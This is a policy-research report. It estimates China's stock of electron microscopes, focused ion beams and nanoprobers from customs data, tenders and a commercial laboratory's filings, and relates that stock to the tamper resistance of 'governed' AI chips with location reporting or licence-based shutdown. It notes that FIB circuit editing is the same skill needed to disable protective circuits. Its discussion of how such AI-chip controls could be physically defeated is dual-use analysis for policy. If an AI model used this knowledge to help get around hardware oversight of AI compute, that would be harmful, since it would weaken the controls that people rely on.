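# China's access to failure-analysis tools and its domestic electron microscope industry

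## Failure-analysis tools and why China's stock of them bears on governed AI chips

Failure analysis means finding out why a chip does not behave as designed. Engineers test the chip electrically, locate the fault, remove material until they reach it, and measure or photograph it. Chipmakers use failure analysis to raise yield, the share of the chips on a wafer that work. Design companies also use it, for example when a customer returns a part that failed in use. The main instruments are electron microscopes, focused ion beams and very fine electrical probes, and China has mostly imported them.

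These instruments now also matter to AI policy. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and some lawmakers and researchers want these chips to have built-in controls, such as a mechanism that reports the chip's location. Anyone who has the chip can take it to a laboratory and try to study or alter that mechanism. The laboratory's success would depend partly on the same equipment that factories use to find faults.

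### One faulty chip, from test to image

In a processor's final electrical test, a tester feeds signals into the chip and compares the outputs with the correct ones. If the chip fails, diagnostic software uses the pattern of errors to list suspect circuits. This tells the engineer roughly where the fault is, but not what is physically wrong. *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, by Kirby and Gu, describes what usually follows: engineers locate the fault more closely, remove the layers above it, probe single transistors electrically, prepare a thin sample and image it. Kirby and Gu work for Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large American maker of these tools, so their account of which instruments a laboratory needs also serves to sell them. The sequence itself is less open to doubt, because *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026) reports three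 cases from 2-nanometre test circuits in which engineers worked in much the same order.

*Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025) lists thermal imaging, the detection of faint light from the chip, and laser scanning as the long-established first steps in finding a fault. A short circuit warms its surroundings, and a leaking transistor can give off a weak glow. A laser swept across the powered chip heats each spot in turn, and the current through the chip changes when the beam crosses a bad connection. Engineers generally work from the back of the chip, because infrared light passes through silicon. According to Kirby and Gu, optical methods can locate a fault to within some hundreds of nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

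To see finer detail, the engineer switches from light to electrons. A scanning electron microscope, or SEM, sweeps a focused beam of electrons across a surface and collects the electrons that come off it. A computer builds the image point by point from the strength of that signal. The voltage on a wire affects how many electrons escape from it, so an SEM can also show which parts of a circuit are live and which have lost their connection. Kirby and Gu say electron-beam probing has ten times the resolution of optical methods, enough to narrow the search to a few transistors. For imaging, good SEMs resolve details of about one nanometre, while the simplest desktop models in *Focused ion beam scanning electron microscopy*, a catalogue on Thermo Fisher Scientific's Chinese site, resolve about 15. Anderson's *Electron Microscope Price, including Cost of 50 Different Models* puts the price of a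 new SEM at $70,000 to $1 million and a used one at $2,500 to $550,000.

The suspect transistor still lies under ten or more layers of metal wiring, which a focused ion beam (FIB) can remove. A FIB scans the chip much as an SEM does, but it uses ions, charged atoms more than 100,000 times heavier than an electron, which knock atoms out of the surface. With a suitable gas in the chamber, the beam can also deposit metal or insulator. A dual-beam instrument (FIB-SEM) adds an electron beam, which lets the operator watch while the ion beam cuts. Laboratories use xenon ions to strip layers and a finer gallium beam for precise cuts.

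Shanghai Jiao Tong University has a dual-beam of this kind, an Auriga from the German maker Zeiss. The university's *Dual-beam focused ion beam system (FIB)* gives the Auriga's resolution as 2.5 nanometres or better for the ion beam and 1 nanometre or better for the electron beam. Instrument Business Outlook's *Combined FIB-SEM*, from about 2015, put the price of a dual-beam at $750,000 to $2.5 million. The leading suppliers at the time were FEI, an American firm that Thermo Fisher later bought, and JEOL and Hitachi of Japan.

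Once the wiring is removed, the engineer can measure the transistor itself, which is called nanoprobing. A nanoprober is usually pictured as an SEM with several extremely sharp needles inside the chamber, each on its own positioner. The engineer watches the live image, lands the needles on the contacts of one transistor, and records how much current flows at each voltage. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Nanoprobing* stresses that the electron beam must run at very low energy, because a stronger beam could change the transistor's behaviour. A second type of nanoprober locates the contacts by touch, using the tip of an atomic force microscope, and Thermo Fisher Scientific sells both types. The first type presumably costs at least as much as a good SEM, since it contains a high-resolution one.

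Nanoprobing normally comes before the final cut because it tells the engineer where to cut. (Kirby and Gu mention a newer technique in which engineers cut out a sample first and then probe a single channel of the transistor in it.) The dual-beam then carves out a lamella, a slice usually under 100 nanometres thick, and a tiny manipulator lifts it onto a holder. On advanced chips the slice has to be much thinner, 10 to 30 nanometres according to Thermo Fisher Scientific. If the engineer cuts in the wrong place, the slice will miss the fault and the whole job must start again on another chip. If the chip was sent back by a customer, there may not be another. Thermo Fisher, which sells nanoprobers, says nanoprobing can raise the success rate of this last stage to as much as 90 percent, several times the usual figure without it, but gives no data to support this.

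The lamella then goes into a transmission electron microscope, or TEM. The electrons pass through the sample instead of coming back off its surface, and magnetic lenses spread them into an enlarged image. The beam voltage is far higher than in an SEM, commonly 200,000 or 300,000 volts. JSNN's *Advanced Microscopy*, the equipment list of an American university facility, includes a 200,000-volt TEM that resolves 0.19 nanometres, less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon. Detectors beside the sample can identify the chemical elements in it. In our example, the image might show a contact that stops short of the transistor, or a trace of metal where there should be none. The factory can then look for the production step that caused the defect.

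TEMs are usually the most expensive machines in the laboratory. GlobalSino, an online microscopy reference, gives an older price range of $1 million to $4 million, and Anderson puts the most expensive electron microscopes of any kind at $10 million. Renting time on a TEM can cost much less than buying one. The facility on the JSNN list charges companies $160 an hour for its TEM and academic or government users half that.

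### Why smaller transistors need finer tools

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The chip has an area of about 8 square centimetres, so each square micrometre holds roughly 100 transistors. If optical methods narrow a fault down to a square half a micrometre wide, any of about 25 transistors could be responsible. That precision could have been enough for a factory when a single transistor filled most of the square.

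The slice's thickness matters as well as its width, because a TEM image flattens everything in the slice into one picture. If the slice is thicker than the feature the engineer wants to see, material in front of or behind that feature blurs the view. *STEM EBIC as a Quantitative Probe of Semiconductor Devices* (2025) notes that device features are now routinely less than 10 nanometres across, which is why makers of dual-beams compete to cut the thinnest slice. (Names such as "5-nanometre" refer to a generation of manufacturing technology, not the size of any one part.) The same paper shows that the ion beam changes the electrical properties of the thin sample it cuts. This damage matters more in thinner samples, because the damaged surface layer makes up a larger share of them.

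Transistors have also changed shape. In the newest designs, the gate, which switches the current, wraps around several stacked channels, so a defect can be inside the structure where it isn't visible from above. Some manufacturers are also moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. That metal blocks the infrared light that optical methods depend on, so the laboratory has to cut into the chip with a focused ion beam (FIB) before it can search for the defect. Kirby and Gu write that most failure-analysis work now needs some kind of FIB preparation.

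Better machines solve only part of the problem of diagnosing chip faults. *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026), a survey of people in the industry, describes how faults have spread from the transistor to the joints between stacked chips, the package and the paths that carry heat away. Diagnosis increasingly means combining electrical, thermal and imaging results from several tools and teams into one explanation, which a laboratory could do badly even if it owned all the instruments.

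### Governed accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models, and a governed accelerator has built-in mechanisms that report, limit or license its use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss several such mechanisms, including ones that report a chip's location, keep a trustworthy count of the work it does, and slow or stop it when a digitally signed licence runs out. Most of these do not exist yet. Ansari rates software-based location checks as achievable in the near term, but on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. Legislators have also started with location, because of smuggling. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip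 Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with some means of detecting such diversion. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic on-site audits would count, so the bill does not necessarily require new hardware. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

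Designers of governed accelerators have to plan for the chip's owner being the attacker. Chip security has mostly aimed to protect users from outsiders who want their data, but a mechanism that restricts the user has to work while the user holds the chip and can attack it with whatever time and equipment they have. Tamper resistance is how hard and costly it is, in that situation, to alter or read out the chip's protected parts. O'Gara and colleagues define it in terms of money, so that a tamper-resistant design puts an attack beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all of them. A state with a well-equipped laboratory is the hardest attacker to resist. Ansari expects such laboratories to be able to inspect and modify individual chips, but not to do so economically for thousands of them.

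The same instruments are used for attacking chips and for routine laboratory work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University offers its dual-beam for circuit repair, failure analysis, preparing TEM samples and making small research structures. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the methods manufacturers need for inspecting and modifying their own chips also help attackers, and that SEMs and FIBs are getting cheaper. Defenders use these machines too, since a cross-section of a suspect chip can reveal tampering. A record of a laboratory buying a dual-beam is therefore evidence of what it could do, but very weak evidence of what it intends. Having the machine also doesn't guarantee success against a protected chip, because the density that makes faults hard to find also helps hide security features.

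This leaves four questions about China. The first is whether it has the tools. Desktop SEMs and atomic-resolution TEMs must be counted separately, because both are electron microscopes but only the TEM can finish the job described above. The second is whether China can keep the tools working. Ion sources wear out, and Thermo Fisher Scientific promises Chinese customers in its catalogue field engineers and certified spare parts from a global network, on which an imported machine may depend for years after delivery. The third is whether China can make the tools without foreign parts and at the precision that current chips demand. The fourth is whether it has enough people with the skill to use them, since one bad cut can destroy the only sample.

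## Imported instruments in China as counted from customs data and public tenders

China has no published count of its electron microscopes. The Chinese Electron Microscopy Society would be an obvious body to survey them, but no such survey is known. Any estimate of the installed base (the instruments in working use) therefore has to start from what importers and buyers report each year, mainly in customs declarations and public tenders. These records make it fairly certain that China has several thousand imported microscopes, but they are much less useful for estimating the number of dual-beams and almost useless for nanoprobers.

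### A register without a published total

The government collects the information needed for a census. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on universities and research institutes to open their large publicly funded instruments to outside users. The science ministry then built a national online platform for these instruments, according to the National Science and Technology Infrastructure Center's official guide, *国家重大科研基础设施和大型科研仪器开放共享政策制度和典型案例学习辅导三十问* (2021). The ministry also began to grade institutions on how well they share their instruments and to check whether new purchases duplicate existing ones.

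*统计表填报说明*, the instructions for a return covering 2018, requires institutions to report every scientific instrument that cost 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) or more, along with hours of use, samples tested and fees earned. University listings include a code for the type of instrument, as in *Desktop scanning electron microscope*, Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's entry for a Hitachi machine. An official with access to the whole database could presumably count the SEMs and TEMs quickly, but no such total is known to be public. It would also leave out private companies, including many chip factories.

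### Customs records

Customs officials worldwide classify goods under a numbering system that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. Heading 9012 covers "microscopes other than optical microscopes; diffraction apparatus", and parts for them. China puts all complete instruments under this heading in one tariff line and charges no duty on them, according to Treayo's online tariff guide *What is the China import tariff for HS 90121000?* A desktop SEM and an atomic-resolution TEM therefore differ only in price in the statistics.

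The heading also includes machines that have little to do with failure analysis. India has a separate line within it for electron microscopes with equipment for handling whole wafers, as Treayo shows. Chip factories use these microscopes to check production as it runs. The heading could also miss some dual-beams. A different heading covers machines that remove material with ion beams, so an importer might declare a dual-beam as a machine tool instead of a microscope.

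*China - Import of Microscopes Other Than Optical Microscopes and Diffraction Apparatus* has the longest run of yearly import values, covering 2015 to 2019. The Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC), a trade-data site, has a total for 2022. The only figure for 2025 is in *China Import Data for Electron Microscopes Under HS Code 9012*, from the data vendor TradeInt.

| Year | China's imports (US$ million) | What the figure covers | Source |
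|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 369 | Whole instruments | *China - Import of Microscopes* |
| 2016 | 493 | Whole instruments | *China - Import of Microscopes* |
| 2017 | 591 | Whole instruments | *China - Import of Microscopes* |
| 2018 | 812 | Whole instruments | *China - Import of Microscopes* |
| 2019 | 797 | Whole instruments | *China - Import of Microscopes* |
| 2022 | 762 | Instruments and parts | OEC |
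| 2025 | 2,055 | Unclear | TradeInt |

Imports more than doubled between 2015 and 2018 and then levelled off. The 2022 figure includes parts, but these make little difference because China imported only $43 million of them in 2019, according to *China - Import of Parts and Accessories for Non-Optical Microscopes*. OEC ranks China as the world's largest importer in 2022, followed by the United States with $444 million and South Korea with $422 million.

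Most of the instruments come from a few countries. According to OEC, the Netherlands supplied $207 million worth in 2022, Japan $144 million, Czechia $127 million, the United Kingdom $74 million and Germany $47 million. The country of origin doesn't reliably show whose technology is in a machine. The United States is missing from this list because the American company Thermo Fisher builds many of its microscopes in Brno, Czechia, and Eindhoven, the Netherlands.

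Czechia has since become a much more important supplier. Trading Economics' *China Imports from Czech Republic of Optical, photo, technical, medical apparatus* puts China's microscope imports from Czechia at $367 million in 2023, compared with the $225 million from the Netherlands in its *China Imports from Netherlands of Microscopes Other than Optical Microscopes*. Czech microscope exports to China were $484 million in 2025, according to Trading Economics' *Czech Republic Exports of optical, photo, technical, medical apparatus to China*. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Czech-China Economic Ties* lists electron microscopes among the main Czech exports to China in 2024.

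Exporters' figures for this trade do not match China's. OEC puts Czech exports to China in 2023 at $247 million, which is $120 million less than the Chinese import figure. Routing may explain part of the gap. Czechia sent another $273 million of these instruments to the Netherlands that year, making it by far the largest supplier of Dutch imports in OEC's data. Some of those microscopes probably went on to China, where customs officials would still have recorded them as Czech. Microscopes also reach mainland China through Hong Kong, which shipped $72 million of them there in 2023, nearly everything it exported under the heading. According to OEC, Hong Kong had bought most of its own supply from Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. Adding up the exporters' figures will therefore count some machines twice and credit others to the wrong country.

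The $2.05 billion total for 2025 is more than two and a half times the 2019 value, and no second source confirms it. The same TradeInt page lists Indonesia and India as origins of recent shipments, though neither country is a significant maker of electron microscopes. Still, if the total is right, Czechia supplied a little under a quarter of it, which is not an implausible share. The Czech figures alone are good evidence that imports have risen since 2022, but they don't show whether the total has doubled.

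### The 300, the 534 and the 70 percent

Customs data give the value of imports, but estimating the stock requires the number of machines. Three figures appear in the press and in market reports, and all of them become less credible when one looks for their origin.

In 2022 China spent 3 billion yuan to import 300 TEMs, according to The Korea Times' *China enters hi-tech imaging race with new 'core' electron microscope*. The Korea Times took its story from the *South China Morning Post* and credits the number to *Guangzhou Daily*. A research institute in Guangzhou, Bioland Laboratory, had just unveiled a Chinese-made TEM, in January 2024 according to Global Times' *China debuts first homegrown transmission electron microscope, breaking foreign monopoly* (2024). A large import bill made this local success look larger. The original *Guangzhou Daily* article has not been found, so how the newspaper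 got the number is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company develops transmission electron microscope for chipmaking industry* repeats the figure from the same chain of reports but describes the buyers as "Chinese companies", which would wrongly exclude universities.

The number nonetheless implies a believable average price of 10 million yuan per microscope. Henan Polytechnic University (2025) agreed to pay 13.99 million yuan (about $2 million) for one TEM with a field-emission source, a sharper and more expensive type of electron source. That price includes transport, installation, training and tax, and simpler TEMs cost less.

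The figure of 300 TEMs seems to fit less well with the trade totals. At the 2022 exchange rate, 3 billion yuan was about $446 million, or 58 percent of everything China imported under heading 9012 that year. The Korea Times also cites an estimate of $825 million for the global TEM market in 2022, which would mean that China bought more than half. Yet China's imports of all non-optical microscopes came to less than 30 percent of what the five largest exporting countries sold. Chinese buyers may favour TEMs, or the market estimate may be too low, but the figure of 300 could also be too high.

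Guanyan, a Chinese seller of market research, reports from a count of tenders that buyers ordered 534 SEMs for 1.8 billion yuan in 2025 (观研报告网, *中国扫描电子显微镜行业发展趋势分析与未来前景研究报告（2026-2033年）*, 2026). The orders came from 385 buyers and went to 26 brands. Universities accounted for 58.6 percent of the spending, industrial companies for 19.2 percent and research institutes for 13.0 percent. Buyers in Beijing spent 260 million yuan, more than twice as much as those in any other province or city. Guanyan cites only its own compilation as the source of the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

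The 534 total includes Chinese brands, of which CIQTEK (国仪量子) did best, so it is not a count of imports. It also counts a small SEM the same as a machine that could image a modern chip. The average price was about 3.4 million yuan, close to the 3.45 million that Nanjing Forestry University (2025) budgeted for a field-emission SEM. The Shanghai Environmental Monitoring Center, however, asked for a small SEM with a main unit no more than 50 centimetres wide, for 1 million yuan, to study diatoms, a kind of microscopic algae.

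A tender also records a purchase, and the machine may arrive much later. Henan Polytechnic, for example, signed its contract in November 2025 and gave the supplier twelve months to deliver. Private companies generally do not have to publish what they buy. Guanyan puts total Chinese demand for SEMs in 2024 at 547, which is close to the tender count for the following year. Both numbers probably reflect mostly publicly recorded purchases, because if 547 were the whole market, private factories would be buying hardly any.

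The claim that foreign brands hold 70 percent of China's SEM market has the weakest basis of the three. It appears without a source in 中华网's *高端电镜自主破局，筑牢先进制造“纳米之眼”* (2026), an article on the news portal China.com promoting Huiran, a Chinese SEM maker. The article does not specify whether the share is by value or by number of machines, or whether it covers yearly sales or all installed machines. If foreign SEMs cost more than Chinese ones, a 70 percent share by value would mean a smaller share of the machines. If Chinese brands have gained market share only recently, a 70 percent foreign share of yearly sales would mean a larger share of installed machines. Huiran wants to sell replacements for imports, so a high foreign share helps its marketing. A high share is still plausible, since Guanyan also describes the high end of the market as dominated by imports.

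### Instruments and hours at universities and academy institutes

Facilities' descriptions of their own equipment provide a check on these totals, and some also include how long the machines last and how heavily they are used.

The fullest record of an imported microscope's use comes from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Ningbo. *Open Management Strategy and Utilization Rate Improvement for Scanning Electron Microscope* (Jiang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers a Quanta 250 FEG, an imported field-emission SEM that the institute has had since 2011. From 2017 to 2024 it ran for an average of 5,434 hours a year, or 62 percent of the hours in a year. Use fell to 4,298 hours in 2020 because of the pandemic and peaked at 7,088 in 2021. The microscope runs this much because trained students and staff operate it themselves, some at night and at weekends. Its managers call its resolution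 only middling, but more than 80 percent of the institute's research groups rely on it for routine work.

Shaoxing University, in the same province, uses its SEM far less. *Practice and Exploration on Operation and Management of Scanning Electron Microscope* (He, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 1,000 hours of use a year and lists the SEM among the university's most heavily used instruments. The two institutions may not measure hours in the same way. The instructions for the national return, for example, count warm-up and necessary processing afterwards as well as the measurement itself. Even so, two microscopes that look identical in a census could differ about fivefold in how much they are used.

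Some universities have fleets that would be large in any country. Fudan University's *复旦大学电镜中心简介*, an introduction to its electron microscope centre in Shanghai, reports more than 40 microscopes worth at least 5 million yuan each, which implies a collection worth at least 200 million yuan. In Guangzhou, the electron microscopy centre of South China University of Technology lists at least five TEMs, two dual-beams and two SEMs, all with Thermo Fisher model names. Three of the TEMs have lenses that correct for aberration, the blurring that ordinary magnetic lenses cause. The dual-beams are a Helios 5 CX and a Helios 5 Hydra, both from a recent product generation.

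TEMs built for frozen biological samples are among the most expensive microscopes that laboratories buy, so they push up China's import bill without adding much to its capacity for failure analysis. ShanghaiTech University has three 300,000-volt Krios microscopes and a smaller Talos Arctica of this kind. Its notice about fees, *关于生物电镜平台设备收费标准调整事宜*, reports a clear drop in demand and spare hours on some machines. It proposes halving the price for outside users of the oldest Krios, from 13,000 to 6,500 yuan for 24 hours.

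ShanghaiTech's price list includes rates for outside users, and the Ningbo institute also tests samples for companies. An organisation that owns no microscope can therefore often rent time on one, so a list of owners understates how many people have access.

### From yearly purchases to a working stock

The stock of machines in a country equals yearly purchases multiplied by service life, if both stay constant. For example, if China imported 300 TEMs a year and each lasted 15 years, it would have 4,500 imported TEMs.

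Fifteen years is a reasonable starting assumption for a microscope's service life. The Ningbo SEM ran for 4,519 hours in 2024, its thirteenth year after installation. South China Normal University still lists a TEM from the Japanese maker JEOL that entered service in April 2011 (*200kV Transmission Electron Microscope (No:14UC0052)*), and the Hitachi desktop SEM at XJTLU dates from 2013. These examples are biased towards long lives because universities usually remove scrapped microscopes from their websites. A listing also doesn't prove that the machine works. Ten years is a more cautious assumption, while 20 is possible for a well-kept instrument.

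China's imports under heading 9012 were worth less than half as much in 2015 as in 2022. If the number of TEMs grew in proportion to that value, China imported about 145 in 2015. A long-run average of 200 TEMs a year is therefore easier to defend than 300.

The same problem affects SEMs. Guanyan reports that demand grew by 10.4 percent a year from 2018 to 2024, which implies about 300 machines in 2018. Extending that rate back to 2011 gives an average of roughly 325 machines a year through 2025. If 70 percent were foreign, China bought about 230 foreign machines a year. Applying the same share to the 2025 tender count of 534 gives 375. The full 534 can serve as a high case, assuming that purchases by private companies offset the Chinese machines in the count.

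| Instrument and assumption | Per year | 10-year life | 15-year life | 20-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEM, allowing for smaller imports in the past | 200 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| TEM, press figure for 2022 | 300 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| SEM, 70 percent of average demand since 2011 | 230 | 2,300 | 3,450 | 4,600 |
| SEM, 70 percent of the 2025 tender count | 375 | 3,750 | 5,625 | 7,500 |
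| SEM, whole 2025 tender count | 534 | 5,340 | 8,010 | 10,680 |

Assuming a 15-year life instead of a 10-year life raises every estimate by half, and so does assuming 300 TEMs a year instead of 200. Both inputs are uncertain enough that neither is the main source of error. The highest numbers in the 20-year column are the least likely, because they assume that China was already buying at today's rate in the mid-2000s. Sensible ranges are 2,000 to 4,500 imported TEMs and 2,300 to 8,000 imported SEMs.

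The recent growth in Czech shipments could raise the TEM range somewhat. If China had imported 600 TEMs a year from 2023 to 2025 instead of 300, the total would be 900 higher. The number relevant to chips is lower because some TEMs are biological microscopes, but their share is unknown.

Whether China has 2,000 TEMs or 4,500 would matter if it wanted to diagnose faults across dozens of chip factories. A state laboratory studying the protected parts of one AI chip needs only one good set of instruments, so on these numbers a shortage of TEMs is very unlikely to stop it.

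### Chip factories, dual-beams and nanoprobers

The evidence is weakest for chip factories. There is no public count of the microscopes in their own laboratories. Industrial companies accounted for about 350 million yuan of the SEM tenders in 2025, enough for roughly 100 machines at the average price, but battery makers and steelworks also use SEMs, so chip factories are only some of these buyers. Tom's Hardware assumes that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, already uses TEMs to improve its yields. This is almost certainly true, because it is very hard to develop an advanced manufacturing process without them, but it doesn't indicate how many SMIC has. Customs data include the factories' imports but don't separate them from those of universities.

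Subtracting the estimated value of TEMs and SEMs from total imports gives a very rough figure for dual-beams. China's 2022 imports under heading 9012 were worth about 5.1 billion yuan, of which the 300 TEMs would account for 3 billion. Guanyan's growth rate implies demand for about 450 SEMs that year. If 70 percent were foreign, at 3.4 million yuan each, they would account for another 1.1 billion. This leaves about 1 billion yuan for dual-beams, wafer-inspection machines, diffraction apparatus and parts. If all of it was spent on dual-beams at 10 million yuan each, near the middle of the price range that Instrument Business Outlook gave in about 2015, China bought about 100 of them. At that rate it would accumulate 1,000 to 1,500 in 10 to 15 years.

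The true number may well be lower, because some of the money certainly went on other things. It could also be higher if importers declared many dual-beams as machine tools, or if the 300 TEMs are an overestimate. South China University of Technology has two dual-beams and at least five TEMs, and the same ratio across the country would give 800 to 1,800 dual-beams. One well-funded university is a poor basis for a national ratio, but the two methods do not contradict each other. The data support only a rough estimate of several hundred to about 1,500.

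Customs data and public tenders do not give even a rough count of nanoprobers in China. Nanoprobers have no Chinese tariff line of their own, and no public tender count or market estimate for them is known. Many of the chipmakers, design companies and supporting laboratories that use them buy privately. Few other organisations have a use for one, so China probably has far fewer nanoprobers than dual-beams. Dozens seems more likely than thousands, but that is a guess based on who the customers are.

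Some universities can do simpler electrical work at this scale. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, offers tests of device electrodes using the manipulator in its dual-beam, which can also take electrical measurements. The university's description does not suggest that the machine can nanoprobe single transistors in a modern processor.

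## Equipment disclosed by commercial and state failure-analysis laboratories

Companies that sell failure analysis need much the same instruments as a chip factory's own laboratory, including nanoprobers, which hardly appear in customs data and tenders. Listed companies also have to explain to investors what they spend on these instruments. Wintech Nano (胜科纳米) of Suzhou, a third-party laboratory that other firms pay to analyse their chips, has done this in unusual detail.

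Wintech listed in Shanghai on 25 March 2025, according to the notes to its 2025 accounts (*财务报表附注*). In 2026 it asked to sell about 1 billion yuan of new shares, mainly to pay for laboratories and instruments. In August the exchange asked whether Wintech needed them. The company's October reply, *向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复* (2026), includes figures that laboratories rarely publish, such as how much Wintech spent on nanoprobers and how heavily it uses them.

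### What Wintech bought

Wintech's first share sale raised 297 million yuan after costs, all for an instrument project at its Suzhou headquarters that it finished in March 2026. Wintech's reply breaks down the spending by machine type and gives each type's utilisation, which is the hours it ran as a share of the hours the company estimates it could have run.

| Instrument | Spending (million yuan) | Share of spending | Utilisation to June 2026 |
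|---|---|---|---|
| FIBs, including plasma FIBs | 128.6 | 46% | 82% |
| Nanoprobers | 37.7 | 14% | 134% |
| TEMs | 29.1 | 10% | 119% |
| These three types together | 195.3 | 70% | 95% |
| SEMs and other instruments | 81.9 | 30% | Not given |

The table gives amounts of money, but the number of machines can be estimated from it. The 95 percent for the three types together is an average weighted by the time each type was available. It is much closer to the figure for FIBs than to the other two, so FIBs must account for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the available time. If every machine was available for equally long, there would be about 12 FIBs for two nanoprobers and three TEMs. The average prices would then be 19 million yuan for a nanoprober, 10 million for a TEM and 11 million for a FIB.

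Other combinations also fit, such as three nanoprobers, three TEMs and 15 FIBs. A reasonable guess is that Wintech bought 10 to 15 FIBs, two or three nanoprobers and two or three TEMs. The implied FIB price is close to the 10 million yuan assumed earlier for a dual-beam. The nanoprobers look at least as expensive as the TEMs, which helps explain why so few organisations own a nanoprober.

Wintech's whole fleet is larger, since it also has laboratories in Nanjing, Fujian, Shenzhen, Qingdao, Beijing and Singapore. The company charged 111 million yuan of depreciation to failure analysis and materials analysis in 2025, according to *有关财务问题回复的专项说明* (2026), a review of the financial parts of the answer by its accounting firm, Zhonghui. Wintech's plans for new laboratories depreciate machines over seven years. If that is typical, and about a tenth of the depreciation was for buildings, the company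 was using instruments that had cost about 700 million yuan. At the mix and prices above, that would buy around 30 FIBs, seven or eight TEMs and five nanoprobers.

The estimate for nanoprobers is the weakest. Wintech's feasibility report for its share sale, *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集资金使用可行性分析报告* (2026), divides the company's services into generations: circuit modification, then SEM work, TEM work and, most recently, nanoprobing, with a fifth generation still in development. The older laboratories may therefore have few or no nanoprobers.

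Seven years is also much shorter than the 15-year life assumed above for university microscopes. Machines can outlast their accounting lives, which range from three to ten years for Wintech's machinery. But a company that competes for work on the newest chips will probably replace its best machines long before they stop working. A national count based on a 15-year life therefore includes many instruments that run well but are too old for that work.

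### How busy the machines are

Wintech attributes utilisation above 100 percent, such as the figure of 134 percent, to overtime. It counts 20 hours a day as full use, to allow for maintenance, adjustment and changes of parts, and also makes an allowance for holidays. Two listed companies that test finished chips and wafers make similar assumptions, with one counting 80 percent of 24 hours as full use and the other 90 percent.

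Longer daily hours can't explain the whole figure, because a machine running 24 hours a day would reach only 120 percent. Wintech must therefore exclude many days from its theoretical year and run the nanoprobers on some of them. If it counts 250 working days, full use is 5,000 hours a year. The nanoprobers would then be running at a rate of about 6,700 hours a year, the TEMs at 5,900 and the FIBs at 4,100. The SEM in Ningbo described earlier averaged 5,434 hours, so Wintech's use of its machines is heavy but not extraordinary.

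On these assumptions, the FIBs are idle for more than half of the hours in a year. Wintech could count at most about 327 days, because with any more, the nanoprobers would have run for more hours than there are in a year. Even then, the FIBs would be idle almost 40 percent of the time. Some idle time is unavoidable because machines need maintenance and, according to Zhonghui's note, there are gaps while samples move from one step to the next. The rest is mostly nights, weekends and holidays, which the company could use if it had the staff and a reason to pay them.

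The percentages themselves also warrant some caution. Wintech was trying to convince the exchange that it needed more machines, so high utilisation helped its case. The exchange told Zhonghui to check the revenue forecasts and the investment budget, but it asked only the sponsor, Huatai United Securities, to check the answer that contains this table. The sponsor is also the lead underwriter of the share sale. The figures cover the period since the machines entered service, which may be only a few months for some.

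Zhonghui's note gives a wider range for 2025. The main types of instrument that Wintech plans to buy for Qingdao ran for about 1,400 to 6,100 hours each at its existing laboratories. The low end averages less than four hours a day. The company says a few were still building up to normal use, which may explain the low figure.

Wintech sends work to other laboratories when it is temporarily short of machine time or when a job is beyond its abilities, according to Wintech Nano (2026), the summary of its annual report for 2025. In 2025 it spent 5.8 million yuan on outside testing for failure and materials analysis, or 1.1 percent of its revenue from those services. It would probably have spent more if demand had regularly exceeded its machine time. Wintech did nearly all of its work itself, although its newest machines may well be full.

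### Customers and falling prices

Wintech has served more than 2,000 customers, including chip designers, contract chipmakers, packaging firms, and suppliers of materials and production equipment. Most of its work supports research and development. The company attributes recent demand for its core tools to the development of advanced manufacturing in China. Chip factories and makers of production equipment pay it to check whether a new etching or coating step worked and whether the transistors behave as they should.

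The list of services covers nearly the whole sequence described at the start, from thermal imaging to measuring single transistors. It also includes circuit modification, which means using a FIB to cut and reconnect the wires of a finished chip. Designers buy this service to test a correction before paying to manufacture a new version. Disabling a protective circuit requires the same skill.

Wintech says it can analyse chips as advanced as the 3-nanometre generation, which could mean anything from imaging a cross-section to diagnosing a fault in a single transistor.

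Its business has grown quickly while becoming less profitable, as the company warns investors at the front of its offering document, *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票并在科创板上市募集说明书* (2026).

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Gross margin | Net profit without one-off items (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 394.0 | 54.3% | 85.9 |
| 2024 | 415.3 | 46.9% | 72.5 |
| 2025 | 529.5 | 40.6% | 56.2 |
| January to June 2026 | 297.4 | 38.1% | 16.1 |

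Wintech blames the decline on depreciation of its new building and instruments, machines that are not yet fully used, and lower prices. Its caseload grew by 23 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 while revenue grew by 16 percent a year, so average revenue per case fell by about 12 percent over the two years. A shift towards simpler jobs could have contributed, but the company also reports that rivals have been cutting prices to win orders and that the market's capacity has increased significantly.

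This suggests that China has no general shortage of failure-analysis tools, because laboratories should be able to raise their prices if machine time were scarce across the country. Most likely, the market has plenty of capacity for ordinary work, while the best FIBs, TEMs and nanoprobers at leading laboratories stay busy.

### A billion yuan for Qingdao and Suzhou

Wintech wants to raise up to 1.014 billion yuan (about $145 million) in a share sale. It would put 459 million into a new laboratory in Qingdao, 473 million into more equipment at its Suzhou headquarters, and 82 million into AI software that draws on its past cases to help diagnose faults. The April 2026 plan was for 1.206 billion yuan and included a centre in Singapore, which Wintech later dropped from the sale. The remaining projects are all in mainland China. In October, the sale still needed exchange approval and registration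 by the securities regulator, according to *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案* (2026).

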